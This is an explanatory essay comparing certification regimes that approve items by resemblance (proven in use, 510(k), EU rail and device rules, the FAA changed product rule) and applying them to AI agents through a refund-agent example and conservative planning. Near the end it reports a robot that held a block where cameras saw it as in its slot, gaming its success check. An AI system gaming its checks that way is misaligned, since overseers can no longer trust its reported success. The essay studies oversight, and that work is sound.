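# Approving AI actions because they resemble approved ones: lessons from proven-in-use certification

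## What it means to approve something because it is familiar

Approval by similarity means accepting a new item without a full assessment because it closely resembles something already accepted or has run for a long time without failing. Several safety regimes depend on it. In the United States, a manufacturer can bring many medical devices to market by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on sale. A supplier of industrial control equipment can argue that a component is "proven in use", using its operating record in place of evidence about how it was developed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) groups both with a transport safety rule, "globally at least equivalent", as variants of the principle that a new or modified system should be no worse than the existing one.

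Developers and users now extend this reasoning to AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model and tools such as a database, an email account or a payment system to carry out tasks. An agent may be allowed to act without a fresh check because the action resembles earlier ones that a person approved. Here, the reference is the approved item, and an equivalence claim is the claim that a new item is close enough to the reference to skip full assessment. The similarity measure is the set of features, and their weights, used to judge closeness.

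OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the jobs that suit an agent. Suppose an online shop has an agent that proposes refunds and staff who approve them. Over a year the staff approve 4,000 refunds, all for less than $100, all for late or damaged parcels, and all paid to the card used for the order. The agent then proposes a $60 refund for a late parcel, in the usual words, but to a bank account whose number the customer typed into the chat.

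### The inference in four steps

The argument for letting the $60 refund through runs like this:

1. The reference was acceptable.
2. The new item resembles the reference in the features compared.
3. The features left out of the comparison do not matter.
4. So the new item is acceptable.

People tend to state the first two premises, which are easy to check, and leave out the third, that the features missing from the comparison do not matter. The shop's log records no trouble from the earlier refunds, and anyone can see that the amount, the reason and the wording match. But the earlier refunds were safe because they went to the paying card, so only the cardholder could receive the money, whoever was typing in the chat. A transfer to a typed-in account can reach anybody. The comparison omits the destination, so the whole case for approval depends on the third premise.

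In the textbook form of an argument from analogy, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), two things are alike in certain known respects and the first has some further feature, so the second plausibly has it too. Likeness alone cannot support that conclusion, as an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody should infer that congruent line segments do. Some similarities are irrelevant, and no one has found a general rule for telling which.

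John Maynard Keynes sorted the features in such a comparison into known similarities, known differences and features whose status in the new case is unknown. The unknown features are the main difficulty for reviewers. If the shop's log records where each refund goes, a reviewer can notice a changed destination and ask about it, but otherwise the refund to a stranger's account looks identical to the other 4,000.

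The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions for analogies in science. Two of them are that the shared features must be causally connected to the inferred one, and that nobody has shown that the two cases differ in an essential property. The second condition is too weak for approvals, because it can be met simply because nobody has looked for a difference. This matters less in science, where an analogy usually starts an inquiry. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning agreed with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, inferred that metal points might attract lightning too, and concluded, "Let the experiment be made." Approval by similarity uses the same kind of argument to justify skipping the experiment.

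In a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, Graydon (2013) argued that a proven-in-use argument claims that a component worked in one situation, that a second situation is "like" the first, and that the component will therefore work there too. The argument depends on how the assessor defines "like". An assessor who knew the right definition could drop the analogy and argue directly from the conditions under which the component works. Similarly, if the shop can write a rule to pay refunds when the order exists, the amount is below the limit and the money returns to the paying card, it doesn't need to consider whether a refund resembles past ones.

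The objection is strong, but a record can cover conditions that no rule mentions, as long as those conditions stay roughly the same. The 4,000 refunds came out well despite thousands of circumstances that nobody had listed, such as unusual currencies, duplicate orders and customers with two accounts.

### Random faults, systematic faults and the operational profile

Whether they need to stay the same depends on the kind of fault. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related control systems, divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) reproduces its definitions. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, such as a corroded relay or a worn bearing. Engineers cannot predict when it will happen, but they can predict the rate with reasonable accuracy. A systematic failure follows deterministically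 from a cause such as a mistake in the specification or the code, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures removes it. Repairing the unit usually does not help, and recreating the cause can trigger the failure.

Resemblance is a good guide to wear. A bearing of the same make under the same load will last about as long as its predecessor. But software does not wear out. *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) describes it as pure design, so that every software failure traces back to a human error of thought. A clean record can therefore mean either that the fault does not exist or that nothing has triggered it yet. Extra copies give no protection, since they all carry the same fault. If the refund agent never checks who owns the destination account, that flaw was present in all 4,000 approved refunds and did no harm in any of them.

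Systematic faults can still look random from outside, which is why a record of past use can count as evidence. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, model a program as a fixed mapping from sequences of inputs to outputs, where a small share of the possible sequences lead to wrong outputs. The program contains no chance, but its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so it fails at irregular intervals. If the faults are rare and independent of one another, and the pattern of inputs stays stable, the failures follow the same statistics as other rare random events, and past frequency predicts future frequency. They treat chance inside the program, such as a random number generator, in the same way as chance outside it. This is relevant to language models, which usually pick their words partly at random.

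The pattern of inputs has a name. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define an operational profile as the specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. In the simplest case the chance of failure on a given use is

p = Σ q(x) · f(x)

where the sum runs over all inputs x, q(x) is the share of uses in which x occurs, and f(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. The program fixes f and its surroundings fix q. If the refund agent mishandles every typed-in account and such accounts make up none of its cases, p is zero. If the shop starts accepting bank transfers and typed-in accounts rise to 5% of cases, p becomes 5%, though nobody has touched the agent.

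Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Software is full of sharp choice points, as the textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* points out, so a small change in use can produce a large one in behaviour. Musa and Ackerman note that a single input bit may separate a run that succeeds from one that fails. Some transfer between operational profiles, or patterns of use, is still possible. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, derives an adjusted worst-case bound from the change in how often each segment of the code runs. That requires access to the code and a measurement of the new profile,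 so judging that two uses look alike is not enough.

*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) uses an invented case to show how careful people can miss the error. A temperature sensor has run for more than half a million hours across a hundred units without a dangerous failure. Its surroundings are normally at about 100°C but occasionally spike to 500°C, after which operators shut the plant down and the sensor's software restarts. A new customer's plant reaches those extremes for a few hours every day and keeps running. The extremes are within the sensor's specification, so an assessor judges the two uses "sufficiently similar". But heat makes the sensor's newly substituted support chips raise more error signals, the signals fill a log that a restart used to clear, and the software crashes about once a fortnight. Its safety class allows roughly one dangerous failure in ten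 years. The assessor had compared the range of conditions but not how often they occurred, and had no reason to consider the restarts.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn in *Proven In Use* that a thorough engineering review can still miss an assumption the designers never knew they were making.

### Form, mechanism and effect

Two things can resemble each other in form (they look alike or share a structure), in mechanism (they work the same way), or in effect (they bring about the same results). Things that are alike in one of these ways differ in another more often than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes how the pharmacologist Schaumann, in 1934, tested synthetic compounds that all had a chemical structure similar to morphine's, so the structure did not single any of them out. One compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously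 seen only with morphine, and Schaumann guessed from this that it might also kill pain. Tests on animals and then on people confirmed the guess.

Ladkin's sensor shows the limits of resemblance in effect. The chip manufacturer had extensive and sound evidence that the new chip responded to every old instruction exactly as the old chip did. But the new chip was a different physical object and tolerated heat less well.

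The $60 refund has the same form as the earlier ones but a different mechanism, because a card refund reverses an earlier payment and a bank transfer makes a new one. The effect may be the same if the account belongs to the customer, or it may be theft. Store credit would look less familiar than either kind of refund but would probably carry less risk. A similarity measure based on wording and amount would rank these cases in the wrong order. Most comparisons will still rely on form, because anyone can see it in the request, whereas mechanism takes study and effects often appear only afterwards. Some existing practice considers more than form. OpenAI advises developers to rate each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change data, whether its actions are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake.

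### Why regimes take the shortcut

Careful regulators accept equivalence claims despite these problems, partly because full assessment is expensive and never really complete. Musa and Ackerman observe that all but the most trivial programs have many orders of magnitude more possible input combinations than anyone could test. Formal proof also has gaps. Ladkin's supplier verified the repaired software mathematically but still cannot rule out another subtle bug. The realistic alternative to approval by similarity is a partial assessment that costs more, which at the refund desk means review by an employee tired from reading thousands of requests.

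Long use is also evidence. Frequent faults tend to appear early, so a product that has been in service for years, with repairs along the way, has probably lost its worst ones. It is harder to judge how much that record should count in a new setting. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues complain that assessors tend to reuse an old record whole or throw it away, and propose a middle course. In their example, a self-driving car with a clean record from autumn and winter is about to operate in spring and summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous than the old. On their deliberately pessimistic calculation, 1,000 trouble-free winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 summer ones. Extra winter driving then adds less and less, up to a ceiling that depends on the assessor's prior beliefs, including that 90%, so no amount of old evidence can make up for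 doubt about whether the differences between the settings do harm.

Littlewood argues that engineers who do not reuse tried designs run a higher risk of design faults, because they give up what earlier experience taught. *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty* (McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar case for aviation. One airliner design placed all four generator controllers close together beneath a galley sink, and when the sink overflowed it ruined all four. Safety analysts now look for shared causes of that kind, and much of what they know comes from studying past accidents. A radically new aircraft has no such history, so McCormick and colleagues recommend moving in small steps from what is understood.

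*"New" but Not Necessarily "Improved"* (OrthoBuzz, 2014) summarises a systematic review of five innovations in hip and knee implants, covering 118 studies and more than 13,000 patients. None of the five gave patients a meaningful benefit over older designs, and three had higher rates of revision, meaning repeat surgery on the implant. These findings support keeping to established designs. They also give some reason to doubt equivalence claims, because the innovations were themselves variations on familiar implants, and a modified femoral neck or a knee that bends further was enough to make results worse.

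### Actions, plans and models

With AI, three kinds of thing can be approved because they resemble earlier ones. The smallest is a single action, such as the $60 refund. The next is a plan, a sequence of actions towards a goal. A plan can combine familiar steps in an unfamiliar way. For example, changing the email address on a customer's file and issuing a refund are both routine, but an agent that does them in that order could help a thief keep the real customer from finding out. Under a proposal called conservative planning, an AI would prefer plans that resemble approved ones and flag the steps that do not.

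The largest change is replacing the model itself. OpenAI advises developers to build an agent first on the most capable model, record how well it performs, and then try smaller models to see whether the results remain acceptable. This compares the models' effects on a chosen set of tests. Swapping the model also casts doubt on the other two kinds of approval. Schäbe and Braband hold that fixing a bug in a component usually makes it a different component. Replacing the model changes far more than a bug fix does, so the 4,000 approved refunds are then the record of a different agent.

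Koopman and colleagues describe a variant of the proven-in-use argument in which a self-driving car runs with a human safety driver until it has built up enough safe operation to run without one. A shop that stops reviewing an AI agent's refunds after a good year relies on the same argument, but the agent and the reviewers produced that year's results together, so the results don't show how the agent performs alone.

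Several kinds of evidence show how such approvals turn out, but none is enough alone. Statistical theory shows exactly what a clean record proves, but only under conditions that real records seldom meet. Mathematical results on agents that stay close to trusted behaviour are also exact and depend just as much on their assumptions. Accident investigations trace in detail how a particular equivalence claim failed, but investigators rarely study the claims that held. Recall records for medical devices come closer to giving a failure rate, though these products are quite unlike software agents. Experiments on how people and automated classifiers judge an agent's requests, and data on how users grant permissions, concern AI directly, but they cover only a few years and models that developers keep replacing.

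## What the rules for machines and medical devices require

Of the six official versions of approval by similarity compared here, two are engineering standards, IEC 61508 for industrial control equipment and ISO 26262 for cars, which bind a company once a contract, customer or regulator requires them. The other four are law: the EU regulation on railway changes, the US and EU rules for medical devices, and the US rule on changes to aircraft. The six differ widely in what can serve as the reference, which features have to match, how much experience the reference needs, who decides, what follows if the reference later turns out to be unsafe, and whether an applicant must show anything about the place where the new item will work.

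### IEC 61508: a service record in place of a documented development

IEC 61508 grades protective functions, such as closing a valve when pressure climbs too high, by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function in continuous use, SIL 2 means a dangerous failure rate between one in a million and one in ten million per hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Suppliers can calculate the random part of that rate from component data. Systematic faults are harder, and the standard offers several routes for addressing them. Under route 1S, the supplier follows the standard's development rules from the start. This is the more common route, according to *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a guide from the chip maker Analog Devices. Route 2S is proven in use. Route 3S, for existing software, relies on later analysis and testing and needs no operating history.

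The standard, as quoted in *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), defines proven in use as a demonstration that "the likelihood of dangerous systematic faults is low enough" for every safety function using the element to reach its SIL. The element is compared with the same element in earlier service. Since the two should be identical, the comparison is mainly between the earlier setting and the new one.

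*Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, a support page from the automation equipment maker Omron, sets out the conditions. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. If they differ in any way, the supplier must show by analysis and testing that hidden systematic faults are still unlikely enough. The claimed failure rates need a sound statistical basis and adequate data collection. The assessment must also account for the design's complexity and novelty, how much of the risk reduction depends on it, and the consequences of a failure. The approval covers only the functions and interfaces that meet the requirements.

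In the current edition, these conditions are in clause 7.4.10 of part 2. A note in the standard treats "conditions of use" as the operational profile, which includes modes of use, configuration, links to other systems and human factors. As written, this covers the restarts that kept Ladkin's temperature sensor working, but someone still has to notice them. Analog Devices points out that the clause requires an impact analysis of differences between the old and new environments without indicating which differences might matter. It suggests considering the temperature range, clock speed, power supply and spread of input values. The standard therefore leaves the supplier and the assessor to decide most of how similarity is measured.

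Omron lists three requirements that a proven-in-use record, however long, cannot replace: the constraints on hardware architecture, such as those on redundancy; the calculation of dangerous random failures; and the rules for what the system does when it detects a fault. By the same reasoning, a clean year at the refund desk could not replace a payment limit or a procedure for stopping the agent when something goes wrong.

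Analog Devices calculates that SIL 2 in continuous use requires 30 million hours of operation without a failure at 95% confidence, or 46 million at 99%, assuming a constant failure rate. The same calculation gives 3 million hours for SIL 1, but Schäbe and Braband put the SIL 1 minimum at 300,000. The two figures correspond to opposite ends of the range of failure rates that SIL 1 permits. One argument for using the stricter end is that a component is only part of a safety function, so it should account for only a tenth of the permitted failure rate. The 2003 edition of the railway signalling standard EN 50129 was far more lenient. Schäbe and Braband report that it recommended a million hours and at least two years of experience for SIL 3 and 4, without explaining the figure. Analog Devices' calculation would give 300 million hours for SIL 3.

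The operating hours and failure counts also have to be accurate. Suppliers may count spares in storage as running, redundancy can hide a failure, and users tend not to report glitches that disappear. The 61508 Association, an industry group, therefore starts the list of minimum evidence in its *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) with a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. The user also needs recorded hours in service, firmware revision records, evidence about the manufacturer's quality management, proof that someone reviews the data regularly, and evidence that the application is "clearly comparable". A user may hand the assessment to a supplier or system integrator but keeps overall responsibility. The association warns that the route is very demanding, though it looks attractive to users who must supply safety information about components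 they already have.

Software fits the proven-in-use route badly. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 refers suppliers of existing software to clause 7.4.10 of part 2, although part 2 excludes software. In 2013 Ladkin told fellow safety engineers that the German national committee considered the criteria inappropriate, and that most people thought it implausible that companies would have good enough data even for SIL 2. Companies still make such claims. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (2013), Loebl recalls working for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, on a study of one company's claim that its software suited new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without failing. Five decades of continuous running at one site is about 440,000 hours, so reaching the SIL 2 figure would take nearly 70 such sites.

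The German committee drafted about three pages of replacement conditions that year, as a step towards a technical specification. The specification that followed, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), limits proven-in-use claims for reused software to SIL 1 and SIL 2. It requires a description of the software and its previous use, and warns that hidden internal states can change how software runs even when the recorded conditions are identical. This is a serious problem for a language-model agent, because its next action can depend on anything earlier in the conversation, not just the current request.

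If a component fails dangerously in service, the failure is recorded and the supplier needs many more hours of operation to regain the same confidence. According to Analog Devices, some engineers also want the supplier to fix the cause and restart the count from zero. Clause 7.4.10 concerns the decision to accept a component, so plants that have already accepted it depend on their own monitoring to learn of the fault.

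The 2010 edition is still in force. IEC lists the third edition of part 2 as in development, with voting closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). IEC (2010) titled one clause "Requirements for proven in use elements". The draft, CENELEC's *prEN IEC 61508-2:2025* (2025), narrows that title to refer to the "systematic safety integrity" of such elements, which makes it clearer that route 2S covers only systematic faults. IEC has also revised the annex of part 7 that contains the hour counts, adding explanations and examples.

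### ISO 26262: incident rates across a fleet

ISO (2018) includes a "proven in use argument" among the supporting processes in part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The standard grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that the component under review, called the "candidate", may have been used in other vehicle models or other safety-related industries, or may be an off-the-shelf product not intended specifically for cars.

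The candidate must match its record very closely. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes the rule as requiring a completely identical software binary and an identical microprocessor. If something has changed, the manufacturer must analyse the change. The worked example in the guideline that ISO (2012) published alongside the first edition defines the candidate, analyses the changes, and then compares the record with target values.

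The targets limit "observable incidents", which are failures reported to the manufacturer that could have violated a safety goal. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* gives the limits as 1 incident per billion hours for ASIL D, 10 for C, 100 for B and 1,000 for A. The standard's table sets stricter limits of 10 for B and 100 for A. If no incident has occurred, the required service time is 1.2 billion hours for ASIL D, 120 million for C and B, and 12 million for A.

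These totals assume 70% confidence, whereas IEC 61508 uses 95% or 99%. Analog Devices calculates that for a target of one failure per ten million hours, the lower confidence reduces the required hours from 30 million to 12 million. According to the guide, the hours count under IEC 61508 as evidence that systematic faults are unlikely, but under ISO 26262 they show only that failures of all kinds are rare.

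Mass production makes the car industry's required hours easier to reach than they seem. A part installed in a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would reach 1.2 billion hours in a little over three years. Those hours would also cover many drivers, roads and climates, a variety that one chemical plant could not provide even over decades. But the manufacturer counts only the incidents it hears about, and a driver who restarts the car after a warning light may never mention it. The manufacturer makes the decision, subject to review by people independent of the development team.

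*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* accepts proven in use as a basis for machine-learning components in safety-critical products if the strict conditions are met. The difficult condition is that the binary stay the same. A company that retrains its model every month never builds up a record for any version, and a customer who uses a hosted language model may not know when the provider has changed it. A third edition of ISO 26262 is under development, according to the tool vendor LDRA's *ISO 26262*, but ISO has given no release date.

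### The EU rail regulation: a reference system that would still pass today

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) applies when a company changes part of a railway, such as its signalling, its rolling stock or how it organises operations. The company, called the "proposer", first decides by expert judgement whether a safety-related change is significant. The regulation's criteria are the consequences of failure, novelty, complexity, how easily staff can monitor the change, and whether they can reverse it. The proposer must also consider recent changes that it judged insignificant individually, so a long series of small changes should eventually trigger a full assessment.

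For a significant change, the proposer identifies the hazards and chooses how to show that each one is acceptable. It can apply a recognised code of practice, estimate the risk explicitly, or compare the system with a similar one. The comparison is open only if the reference system meets four conditions:

- Use has shown it to have an acceptable level of safety, and it would still qualify for acceptance in the country where the change will take place.
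- Its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system.
- It operates under similar operational conditions.
- It operates under similar environmental conditions.

If these conditions hold, the proposer may treat the risks that the reference system covers as acceptable, and may take safety requirements for the new system from the reference system's analyses or safety records. Those requirements go into a hazard record. If the new system deviates from the reference system, the proposer must show that it is at least as safe, using a second reference system or one of the other two methods. If the proposer cannot show this, it must add safety measures.

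This test compares systems one hazard at a time, so a new level crossing might reuse an old one's solution to the danger of a barrier failing to close but still need a separate analysis of its radio link. At the refund desk, resemblance to earlier refunds could settle the amount but leave the destination open. The test also requires that the reference system would still qualify for approval today, so an old system that remains in service only because nobody has withdrawn its approval cannot support the approval of a new one.

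The regulation sets no minimum number of operating hours for a reference system. In 2015 the European Commission added numerical design targets for technical systems to it, but these are part of explicit risk estimation. An independent assessment body checks that the proposer followed the process and that the results are suitable, but the proposer remains responsible for the decision. If a reference system later proves dangerous, it can no longer meet the first condition for future comparisons. For systems already accepted by comparison with it, the railway has to rely on its hazard record and routine safety monitoring.

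### The US 510(k) test: no different questions

Section 510(k) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a manufacturer to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it markets many kinds of medical device. The FDA then decides whether the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate. Its 2014 guidance on the test puts the decision in this order:

1. The FDA confirms that the predicate is legally on the market. It may be a device sold before 28 May 1976, when the modern device law took effect, or one that entered later, including through a 510(k) clearance of its own.
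2. It compares the intended uses. If they differ, the new device is not substantially equivalent.
3. It compares technological characteristics, meaning materials, design, energy source and other features. If both devices have the same ones, the new device passes.
4. If the characteristics differ, the FDA considers whether the differences raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness". If they do, the device fails.
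5. If the questions are the same, the FDA reviews the test methods and the data to see whether the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A device that fails needs another route to market, such as full premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence.

The fourth step, which checks whether the new technology raises different questions, matters most. The guidance treats a question as different when the new technology raises it, it did not apply to the predicate, and it concerns a significant matter of safety or effectiveness. For the $60 refund to a typed-in account, "Who owns this account?" is a different question because it never arose for card refunds. A reviewer who thought of it would stop the comparison, even if the amounts and wording matched closely. But the step works only if someone thinks of the question, and Hesse's condition about essential differences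 has the same limitation.

The FDA does not require the predicate to have a minimum service record. A device cleared last month can support a new one today, even if few patients have used the older device. Most submissions contain no clinical data, and manufacturers usually rely on laboratory tests of properties such as strength or electrical safety. The FDA considers the setting through the manufacturer's claims about intended use and indications, which state the condition the device treats and the patients it is for. It does not ordinarily require a study of the hospitals or homes where the device will be used.

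A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so small differences can accumulate until a new device is very different from the original, a problem known as predicate creep. The statute bars a predicate only if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it misbranded or adulterated. A manufacturer's voluntary recall does not disqualify it. If a predicate later fails, devices cleared by comparison with it do not automatically lose their clearance, a gap that is prominent in debates over recalls and reform.

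### The EU device regulation: access to the other maker's data

The EU Medical Device Regulation of 2017 uses equivalence more narrowly. Every device must have a clinical evaluation, and a manufacturer can use clinical data from another device in that evaluation if the two are equivalent. The new device must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements itself.

Annex XIV lists three groups of characteristics, and the manufacturer must satisfy all three using the same reference device. The technical group requires similar design, conditions of use, specifications, software algorithms, methods of deployment and principles of operation. The biological group is stricter, because the device must use the same materials or substances, in contact with the same tissues or body fluids, for a similar duration. The clinical group requires the same condition or purpose, the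 same site in the body and the same kind of user, as well as a similar patient population and a similar severity and stage of disease. Any remaining differences must have no clinically significant effect on safety or performance.

These criteria cover mechanism (the principle of operation) and effect (the expected clinical performance) as well as form. EU guidance from 2020 applies the same approach to software. It compares what an algorithm does and how it works in principle, and does not require similar code. This standard would be hard for a language model to meet, because developers can often measure what a model does on a set of tests but can say much less about how it does it.

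The regulation also requires the manufacturer to have sufficient access to data about the reference device. For implants and devices in class III, the highest risk class, a manufacturer normally has to run a clinical investigation. It can avoid one by showing equivalence to a device it already sells, if a notified body (a private organisation that member states designate to assess devices) endorses the claim. To rely on a competitor's device, it needs a contract giving it full and continuing access to the technical documentation, and the competitor's clinical evaluation must itself comply with the 2017 regulation. Competitors seldom have a reason to sign, so in practice high-risk equivalence claims are largely limited to a company's own products. The access requirement also rules out claims based only on brochures and published papers.

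The regulation treats long use separately. It exempts some familiar products, including sutures, staples, dental fillings, screws and plates, from having to undergo a new clinical investigation if sufficient clinical data exist. It does not specify how many years of use or how many patients are needed.

After approval, the manufacturer must keep its clinical evaluation up to date, and its follow-up plan must include data on equivalent or similar devices. Problems found in the reference device should therefore be recorded in the file of the device that relied on it, which the 510(k) test does not require. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device rules to reduce their burden, with lighter clinical-evidence requirements and more room for "well-established technologies". The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal before it can change the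 law.

### The US aviation rule: which version of the requirements applies

A company that wants to change an approved aircraft design can apply to amend its type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) approval of the design. Section 21.101 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, often called the changed product rule, determines which requirements the changed aircraft must meet. By default, the change and every area it affects must comply with the requirements in force on the date of the application.

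Similarity matters in the exceptions. The applicant may use earlier requirements if the FAA finds that the change is not significant. The applicant may also use them for areas the change does not affect, and for affected areas where the newer rule would add little to safety or would be impractical. FAA guidance allows applicants to use relevant service experience to argue that a newer rule would add little, but the regulation itself sets no number of flight hours. The default is less strict for most small aircraft, and the applicant can generally keep to the older requirements unless the FAA finds the change significant in a particular area.

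A change is automatically significant if it alters the general configuration or the principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The rule also requires the FAA to consider the change together with all earlier relevant design changes and all related revisions of the requirements. This guards directly against the drift that the 510(k) chain permits, provided someone can still reconstruct the whole history.

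The older requirements still apply to the aircraft, and the applicant must show that the changed parts comply with them. This shortcut is more limited than a 510(k) clearance because resemblance alone never proves compliance, but it goes further in letting a design remain under decades-old requirements when a new design would have to meet current ones. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967. After two crashes, Congress directed the agency in 2020 to re-examine how it handles amended certificates.

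The FAA makes the findings, although the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking under delegated authority. If an approved design proves unsafe, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or ground the aircraft. A directive applies to products of the same type design where the unsafe condition is likely to exist or develop, so it can cover derivatives already in service.

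### Evidence about the item and evidence about the setting

IEC 61508, ISO 26262, the rail regulation and the EU device regulation all require evidence about the new setting. IEC 61508 is the most exacting, since it requires analysis and testing for any difference in the conditions of use. The rail and device regulations accept "similar" conditions and patients, which leaves more to judgement. The 510(k) test and the aviation rule focus on the item. The FDA compares the devices' stated uses, and the FAA considers the setting mainly when an assumption about operation from an earlier certification is no longer true.

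Suppose the shop moves its AI refund agent from its own website to an online marketplace where strangers sell to one another. Evidence about the item would show that the model, instructions and tools are unchanged, but it would not cover the new mix of customers, some of whom may have joined to collect fraudulent refunds. A test in the style of IEC 61508 would require the shop to examine that mix before relying on its 4,000 earlier approvals.

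Such evidence is hard to gather, so rules that require it may rarely be used. Engineers doubted that companies could assemble the data for a SIL 2 software claim, whereas the FDA clears around 3,000 devices a year through 510(k). That volume is some evidence that the lighter test is workable, but it doesn't show that the comparisons were sound. The rail regulation is a possible compromise. Applicants don't need a vast number of operating hours, but they must justify the comparison for each hazard and analyse whatever the reference system doesn't cover.

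| Regime | Reference | What must match | Experience required | Who judges | If the reference proves unsafe | Evidence about the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, route 2S | The same element in earlier service | Configuration and conditions of use | SIL 2, continuous use: 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence | User or supplier, with an assessor; the user stays responsible | The failure counts against the record; a fix may restart the count | Yes; any difference needs analysis and testing |
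| ISO 26262, part 8 | A candidate with a field record | Software and hardware, with analysis of any change | 12 million hours (ASIL A) to 1.2 billion (ASIL D) without an incident | Manufacturer, with independent review | Incidents raise the observed rate and the hours needed | Yes, through the change analysis |
| EU rail Regulation 402/2013 | A similar system that would still qualify today | Functions, interfaces, operational and environmental conditions | Acceptable safety in use; no set hours | Proposer, with an independent assessment body | It cannot support new comparisons | Yes, for each hazard |
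| US 510(k) | A legally marketed predicate | Intended use; technology, or no different questions of safety and effectiveness | None | FDA | It stays eligible unless the FDA removes it or a court rules against it | Little beyond the stated use |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | A device whose data the maker can access | Technical, biological and clinical characteristics | Sufficient clinical data; no set period | Notified body, for all but the lowest-risk devices | The maker must update its clinical evaluation | Yes: patients, body site, users and conditions of use |
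| US 14 CFR 21.101 | The earlier certified design | Configuration, construction principles and certification assumptions | None; service experience can support an exception | FAA, partly through delegated company staff | Airworthiness directives can reach derivatives | Limited, mainly through the certification assumptions |

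## Where similarity already counts in rules and proposals for AI

Approval by similarity already appears in AI for plans, models and actions. Researchers have proposed it for plans. For models, it appears in a clause of an EU code of practice and in thresholds in developers' own safety policies. For actions, coding agents offer it as a "don't ask again" option.

### Plans: staying close to what people approved before

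Conservative planning is a proposal from Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on AI alignment and mathematics. The proposal is meant for a hypothetical, very capable AI that carries out limited jobs for a user and has no open-ended goals of its own. The user has to explain what a job involves, often through examples, and any set of examples always fits more than one rule.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses a guessing game to illustrate conservative concepts, which are rules that stay fairly simple while accepting as few cases as possible. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits the answers, but it also admits −1 and 9 to the power of 999, which look nothing like the confirmed cases. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" admits only nine numbers, and "all primes between 3 and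 19" only seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still but can never accept anything new.

In the refund desk example, "refunds under $100" corresponds to "all odd numbers". The conservative version is "refunds under $100 for late or damaged parcels, paid to the card used for the order". It excludes refunds to the typed-in bank account, even though nobody ever showed the agent a bad refund of that kind.

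The burrito problem applies the idea to a physical task. An AI must make a burrito that is safe to eat, having seen five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates them doesn't exclude poison, because none of the five other things was a poisoned burrito. The developers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a counterexample, but the AI might still accept one containing ricin, and if they added that too, one containing radioactive iodine. A conservative rule relies on the good examples, which happened to contain no poison of any kind. A long record of approved refunds has the same advantage.

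The comparison has to cover the right features, though. Two burritos can look identical in a photograph even if only one is poisonous, so Arbital proposes that the AI compare the causes of its sensor data, not the data itself. A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* passes on an example from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot, then trained it to produce what it would recognise as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. Adding the positions of the robot's joints to the data apparently solved the problem, but the team knew to add them only after seeing the failure.

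Conservative planning applies the same preference to methods. An AI asked for a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, rather than build one with molecular machinery. Arbital describes the aim as plans similar to "previously whitelisted plans" or to events that already occur in the environment. Similarity to ordinary events is a much weaker safeguard than similarity to approved plans, since many familiar things are harmful. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI that has to produce smiles without inventing new drugs might give people heroin.

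When the best plan includes an unfamiliar step, the AI could ask the user to check that step before going ahead. This would save the user from reviewing the whole plan, but it works only if the danger lies in a single step. An agent that checked each step separately would miss the danger of combining a changed email address with a refund.

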